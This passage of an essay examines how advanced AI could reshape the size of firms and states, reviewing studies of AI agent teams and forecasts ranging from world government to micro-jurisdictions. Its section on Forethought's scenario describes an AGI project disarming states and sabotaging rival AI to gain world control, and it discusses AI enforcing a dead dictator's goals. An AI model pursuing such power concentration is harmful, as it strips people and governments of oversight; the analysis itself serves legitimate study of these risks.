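If AI agents did most of a firm's work, the limits that human nature puts on firm size might disappear. Hadfield and Koh observe in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) that people pass on knowledge slowly and mostly dislike work, so firms have to train and supervise them. A firm could copy what one AI agent learns to all the others, and developers could try to build agents that don't shirk. Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which falling organizational costs cause a sudden change from many specialized firms to a few that operate in many industries.

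They also warn that developers can't be sure what goals an AI agent has learned. A firm of AI agents could therefore have its own agency problem, with subordinates that are harder to understand than people.

In experiments reported in *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found that even AI agents with no conflicting goals can work together badly. They asked agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Catching that many would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

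The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one as project manager and eight as programmers. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 points or less for the two least capable models.

Each programmer on a team was responsible for one part, so teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did. When team members did notice that the program missed patients, they were also less likely to fix the problem. These differences accounted for 84 percent of the gap between teams and single agents, but much less of it on a second task, recommending news articles. Asking the agents to review one another's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge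 of the whole system's safety and give everyone a written statement of the safety goals. All the agents were Claude models, and other companies' models may behave differently.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different person. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The table shows how much of the best possible value the agents achieved with two Claude models.

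| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent serves everyone | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that can send messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that can't | 7% | 2% |

As groups grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. Groups of four and eight outperformed the single agent once they had a lead agent told to rank jobs by value, but groups of sixteen still did not.

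Another of their settings comes close to testing Hayek's argument. Agents had to find appointments for urgent patients at a fully booked clinic. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, separate agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 93 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for a single agent serving everyone. When the facts arrived in pieces over several calls, the separate agents succeeded only 57 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for the single agent.

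But dispersed knowledge didn't cause every failure. In 80 percent of the cases where Opus 5's team failed a patient whose facts were scattered, at least one agent had all the facts, but nobody booked the appointment. Clearer instructions raised the team's success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the single agent's 84.3 percent.

AI agents therefore need management too, although some of it can take no more than better instructions. The results are weaker evidence that AI will favour firms over markets, because the agents shared a budget but had no prices to guide them. If they could have bid for computing time, the most valuable jobs might have gone first without anyone in charge.

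A further problem with using many copies of one model is that they tend to make the same choice at the same time. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports a test in which groups of nine agents had eight jobs to complete. Groups using the model Sol completed 6 jobs on average. Giving every agent in a group the same number lowered the average to 5.1, while giving each agent a different number raised it to 7.25, apparently because this helped them make different choices. Different numbers didn't help groups using the model Haiku, whose agents made the same choice whatever number they had.

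Hadfield and Koh also expect identical agents to make mistakes together. Suppose each of a firm's 100 branches has a 1 percent chance of a serious mistake on any day. If human managers run the branches and err independently, about one branch a day makes a serious mistake. If copies of a single AI run them, there are usually no mistakes, but on one day in a hundred every branch makes the same one. The average number of mistakes is the same, but the firm run by AI is much more likely to go bankrupt. It could reduce the risk by using several different models, but they would be harder to coordinate.

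### How firms differ from states

Even if AI makes firms larger, states won't necessarily grow too, because a firm that manages people badly loses them much faster than a state does. A customer can change shops in an afternoon and an employee can resign, but leaving a state usually means giving up a home and getting another country's permission to enter. Firms also choose whom they hire and what they sell, while a government has to deal with everyone in its territory, including people who would rather belong to another state, and using AI to process more information doesn't resolve those disagreements.

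Competition also corrects the size of firms more quickly than the size of states. A chain that centralizes too much can lose its customers to a nearby rival, but governments can't normally compete for the same territory without a war. Badly run states can last a long time, especially now that the norm against conquest protects them from their neighbours. AI should therefore affect the size of firms sooner than the size of states, and firms should end up closer to their most efficient size than states do.

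Finally, a firm has no monopoly on force. It depends on a state's courts to enforce its contracts and protect its property, and the state can block its mergers, break it up or forbid it to pool its data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that such laws could keep firms smaller than AI would otherwise make them, but note that larger firms have more money to lobby against those laws. A government has no such authority above it, so its size depends on whether its own people and its neighbours accept its borders, or whether it can force them to.

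## What do forecasts say about the size of states in a world with advanced AI?

Forecasts for a world with advanced AI range from a single world government to many private cities. Most forecasters write about who will hold power and say little about borders, so we often have to infer how large they expect states to be. They disagree mainly about how large a lead one AI developer can gain, and about whether governments or private groups will make better use of the same AI tools.

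### One world state

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can stop any threat to its supremacy and controls such things as taxes and the division of territory. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. In support, he cites a historical trend toward ever larger units of organization, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and now international organizations. He adds that surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI could make a singleton easier to create, though cryptography could make some kinds harder.

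The last step in this sequence differs from the others because a city-state that became part of a nation state gave up its army and its taxes, while a state that joins the United Nations keeps both. The number of independent states has almost tripled since 1945. But a singleton doesn't have to be a world state. Two hundred states that all followed and enforced one sufficiently detailed code of conduct would also be a singleton, so Bostrom could be right even if borders stayed the same.

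Taagepera and Nemčok extrapolate the trend to a single world state around the year 3700 by area and 5000 by population. Their combined date of 4600 also includes estimates based on the area and population of the largest state. The breakup of the colonial empires weakens this extrapolation less than it might seem to, because it brought the world back towards the trend. Taagepera's earlier curve for land area gives an effective number of 34 states for 1925 and 29 for 1995, while the actual numbers were 9 and 24.

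The dates are very uncertain. Actual values have differed from the earlier curve by up to a factor of ten, and the curve takes about 1,200 years to fall by that much. Taagepera and Nemčok find that the effective number of states by population tends to be the square root of the number by area. Both numbers should therefore reach 1 in the same year, since the square root of 1 is 1, but the separate curves reach it 1,300 years apart. Taagepera and Nemčok warn that these projections are not predictions, and that the number and size of states have often changed thoroughly within a hundred years. The curves leave out causes, so they can't be used to predict whether AI would speed up the trend or end it.

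Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a much faster route. In its scenario, a project builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can, and makes it obedient. The project must then decide whom the AGI obeys, and the obvious choice is its own governing board. If the AGI can also do AI research, it may soon produce systems far more capable than any person or rival AI. The board could then automate almost the whole economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other states without bloodshed and sabotage their AI projects. The board would be a world government in practice, even if nobody had meant to create one.

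How likely an AI project is to end up governing the world depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and how much the project can do without outsiders. It also depends on who runs the project. Forethought considers a private company the least likely to succeed, because its own government can watch it and take it over. A government has no higher authority above it, but rivals can threaten to go to war or withhold parts for making chips unless it shares the AI. An alliance that included the whole chip supply chain would be harder to stop.

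A simple calculation shows when a threat of war is believable. Suppose a rival expects to lose L if the project succeeds. A war to stop the project would cost the rival w and succeed with probability q. The war saves the rival qL on average, so it attacks if

q > w/L

If L is 100 and w is 30, the rival attacks when its chance of success is above 30 percent. If the project can convince the rival that it would lose only 40, the rival attacks only when that chance is above 75 percent. Forethought therefore wants countries outside the project to receive large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. But a project strong enough to rule the world could break those promises later, just as a central government can stop paying a region once the region has agreed to stay.

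Forethought calls its list of the project's possible powers speculative and gives no probability for the outcome. It prefers that such a government be a coalition of democracies, with a temporary constitution and fixed voting shares weighted by country. One vote per person would let a country seize power by multiplying its citizens, perhaps including digital ones, while one vote per country would give each of about 100 small countries at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States.

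### Could an autocracy become permanent?

A world government would remove some of the ways bad governments end. Bostrom points out that a failing state can lose people to its neighbours, fall to an invader or copy a more successful society, but a world state would have no neighbours. 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice, argues that war, resistance at home and the death of the ruler have brought down totalitarian regimes. But a regime with a large lead in AI could defeat its rivals and detect resistance early, and a dictator could leave his army and police to an AI instructed to pursue his goals after his death.

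This would be a big change from past empires. The median large state stayed above half its peak size for about 130 years. If the risk of decline is constant, it is about 0.5 percent a year, and an empire has about a 1 in 200 chance of lasting a thousand years. For an even chance, its yearly risk would have to be about 0.07 percent.

80,000 Hours estimates that permanent totalitarianism has a less than 1 percent chance of arising over roughly the next century, partly because it guesses that even if such a regime were technically possible, a dictator who tried to create one would have only a 5 percent chance of success. The economist Bryan Caplan gives a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. Nobody has a reliable way to check either forecast. A dictator who wanted to rule through an AI after his death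 would need to be sure that it had learned the goals he intended, which developers can't yet guarantee.

80,000 Hours thinks the most likely route to a permanent autocracy may be for a totalitarian ruler to take over one great power, rather than the whole world, and stay in power. This could happen without changing any borders.

### Same borders, stronger centre

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue that AGI could make a state either too strong or too weak for freedom to survive. They draw on Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that freedom survives only in a "narrow corridor", where the state and society are about equally strong. A state that is too strong becomes a "despotic Leviathan", and one that is too weak becomes an "absent Leviathan" that can't keep order or protect anyone's rights.

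The despotic state arises when monitoring becomes inexpensive. Many laws are tolerable only because the police don't always enforce them. American drivers regularly roll through stop signs at empty junctions, and Tesla's self-driving software learned the habit from them, which led to a recall in 2022. If cameras and AI detected every offence, a government could hold human drivers to the same standard. AI could also take over decisions that local officials now make, which would move power to the few people who control the system.

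In *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays published by the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond cites a study by Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso of the American federal bureaucracy from 1817 to 1905, when railways and telegraph lines were reaching different places at different times. They found that the bureaucracy grew as it became easier for politicians to monitor distant officials. This suggests that easier monitoring expands what a government does within its borders, though it doesn't show that the borders would move.

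Citizens can use AI too. Bullock and colleagues expect a "legibility arms race" in which people hide behind synthetic identities and complicated financial arrangements, while billions of AI agents produce more activity than officials can follow. If private groups adopt AI faster than the government, the country may end up with the absent state instead. A government can still require people to register their identities and AI agents, but that works only if it is strong enough to enforce the rule.

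In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, fight and staff the bureaucracy. Soldiers and officials can also refuse orders. States funded by oil need their citizens less and can ignore them more easily. If AI did most of the work, other states could come to resemble oil states. This could happen without anyone planning it, because governments would adopt AI to keep up with rival states, save money and gain subordinates that don't take bribes or build their own power bases.

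Workers in the United States receive about 60 percent of national income, and a general strike would stop most of the economy. If AI and robots earned 90 percent of income and could run without people, the same strike would cost the government only about a tenth of its tax base. Taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would support people who lost their jobs, but they would depend on the state for money and wouldn't regain the influence they had when it needed their work and taxes.

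The comparison with oil applies best to the United States and China. A government can tax an oil field because the oil is under its own land, but a few American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Most governments would therefore have few AI profits to tax unless they could tax foreign companies, and they would still need their own people.

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a worst case in which the United States and China both use AI to dominate other countries. To keep up with rivals, governments exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data. They then finance the companies, limit competition among them and guard their secrets. This partnership, which Carvalho calls "the AI complex", gradually absorbs industries such as energy and logistics. The world splits into two technological empires, one a coalition of democracies led by the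 United States and the other led by China. Other countries may keep their borders, but an AI company could paralyse a country by cutting off its access to the company's systems, much as a national strike would.

Carvalho's worst case depends on advanced AI staying expensive and hard to copy. He thought cheap, easily copied AI had become much more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a free reasoning model in January 2025. But cheap AI would remove only part of the danger he describes, because elites who could get work and military strength from machines would still have less reason to pay for schools or share power, whoever had built the machines.

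### Smaller or looser units

In essays for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond describes how the absent state might arise. He expects the American government to adapt slowly while private companies adopt AI quickly, so that people turn to companies for services the government used to provide or regulate. He gives the example of ride-sharing apps in New York, where taxis' share of trips fell from about 90 percent to about 10 percent in five years, and the apps' own ratings and tracking took over much of the work of the city's regulators.

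Hammond extends this to schools, courts and policing. In his timeline, tax revenue falls in the early 2030s as income moves from workers to owners of capital and AI accountants make tax returns harder to audit. After 2040, many cities become company towns that scan every car at the gate and pay for security out of land rents. The United States survives only as an "archipelago of micro-jurisdictions", only some of which are prosperous.

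Hammond himself raises the main objection, which is that a patchwork of small jurisdictions invites conquest. They would therefore have to merge, agree on common laws and sign treaties, which is roughly how Europe's nation states formed. In his timeline, strong states also use AI to conquer failed neighbours. So private services could reduce the work of government without making states smaller for long, and conquest could make some states larger.

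Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* offers a more hopeful vision of decentralization. Krier, Bullock and Hammond explain the mechanism in their joint paper. Governments often impose one rule on everyone because negotiating with each person would take too long, but AI agents could do the negotiating.

Suppose a bar would earn an extra 500 a month by staying open late, and the noise would cost each of 200 neighbours 2, or 400 in total. The bar could pay each neighbour 2.20, or 440 in total, and everyone would be better off. But if reaching an agreement costs 5 per neighbour, the negotiations cost 1,000 and the deal fails, so the council has to set a closing time for everybody. If AI agents cut that cost to 0.10 per neighbour, the negotiations cost only 20 and the deal goes through. Shahidi and colleagues also expect AI agents to reduce such costs dramatically.

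Bargains like this would let people with different preferences live under the same government with less conflict. A large state would then be easier to tolerate, and it could leave more decisions to the people they affect. But people can still lie when negotiating is easy, and a neighbour whose consent the bar needs could claim that the noise costs him 50. Someone also has to decide whether the bar has a right to make noise or the neighbours have a right to quiet, and then enforce the agreement. The method works worst for choices that everyone in a state has to share, such as whether to go to war, and disagreements over these choices are the most likely to break states up.

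### Little change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed at which people and organizations change will limit AI's effects on society more than AI's abilities will. For example, AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators change how they work. Kapoor and colleagues don't forecast borders, but their view implies that AI would change states slowly.

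Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department that used a machine learning model to find fake companies. Inspectors confirmed that the companies it flagged didn't exist, but the department had no clear process for acting on the results, so its follow-up was slow and inconsistent.

Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI is close to automating AI research, a step that Forethought's route to world government depends on. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose answers are easy to check and on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

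Slow change can still be large. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, but they also count electricity and the internet as normal. Railways took decades to spread, yet they at least doubled the risk of separatism in the European minority regions they reached. War could also remove some of the delays, since a government that fears defeat may reorganize its army and ministries much faster than in peacetime.

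### What the forecasts imply for the size of states

None of these forecasters uses Alesina and Spolaore's model of state size, so the comparison that follows is an inference from their assumptions and not something they argue themselves. Combining the model's formula for rulers with its formula for administrative costs gives the number of states as

N = √((gad/2 + m)/k)

Here ga is the burden of distance and disagreement, d is the share of people whose consent a government needs, m is the extra cost of administering a large territory, including monitoring, and k is the fixed cost of a government. With the invented values ga = 400, d = 1/2, m = 44 and k = 1, there are 12 states. The table, which also uses invented values, shows how AI might change the number of states.

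| Forecast | Change in the model | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions change slowly | None | 12 |
| Governments monitor people more cheaply | m falls by three quarters | 11 |
| AI agents settle disagreements | ga falls by half | 10 |
| Governments need their citizens less | d falls from 1/2 to 1/8 | 8 |
| Basic services become cheap to provide | k falls by three quarters | 24 |
| All four changes | All of the above | 10 |

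Cheaper monitoring, less disagreement and less need for consent all favour larger states, while cheaper basic services favour smaller ones. These effects nearly cancel out in this example, but the result depends heavily on the fixed cost, k. If k fell by only half, the number of states in the last row would be 7.

Forecasters disagree about whether the fixed cost, k, will fall. In Hammond's timeline, small jurisdictions can buy good services cheaply. In Carvalho's worst case, a state needs enormous data centres to stay independent. If that quadrupled k and nothing else changed, the number of states would fall from 12 to 6.

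Changes in openness to trade could also make states either smaller or larger. Hammond expects robots and cheap local energy to let regions make more of what they need. A region that trades little over long distances loses less by becoming a separate state, which favours smaller states. But if Carvalho's two empires restricted trade with each other, small states would have more reason to join one of them.

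The formula leaves out military reach, which could outweigh all the factors it includes. In Boulding's model, a state keeps its territory only if it is stronger at home than the army a rival can send there. If one AI project could overpower every other state at home, as Forethought imagines, there would be a single world state however much its subjects disagreed. If cheap drones instead made remote regions impossible to secure, a state might lose control of those regions even if it gained from being large.

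### Why borders may stay where they are

The formula gives the number of states that would suit whoever draws the borders, but borders have become very hard to redraw. 80,000 Hours finds almost no open attempts to conquer large territories in nearly 50 years, though it cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a reason not to rely on this. The norm against conquest protects small states, and large states stay whole partly because governments are reluctant to recognize breakaway provinces.

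Nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade a country that has them, or an ally it has promised to defend. If a nuclear war would harm an invader 1,000 times as much as gaining a province would benefit it, the invasion isn't worthwhile when the chance of nuclear war is above one in a thousand. Nuclear weapons don't stop a state from breaking up, as the Soviet Union did despite having thousands of warheads. They would also stop protecting borders if AI let a state disable a rival's weapons before the rival could use them, which is part of what Forethought means by disarming rivals without bloodshed.

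While borders stay fixed, the pressures in the table have to affect something other than states' territory. A government that can monitor people more cheaply may not be able to annex its neighbour, but it can take over decisions that its provinces used to make. States too small to afford their own AI can form an alliance to build it, as Forethought's coalition of democracies would.

States that rent AI from abroad could come to depend on the supplier's government, in a modern form of indirect rule. Taagepera's measurements leave out spheres of influence, so they would not show this change. Suppose one AI power gained effective control over the governments of half the world's land and another gained control over 30 percent, while many small states held the rest. The effective number of states would be slightly below 3 if measured by control, but could still be about 24 by official borders.

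However, a government can buy AI without being ruled by its supplier. If it can switch between several suppliers, or run a free model on its own machines, it can refuse most demands from any one of them. A government with only one supplier might have to obey it even on matters unrelated to AI.
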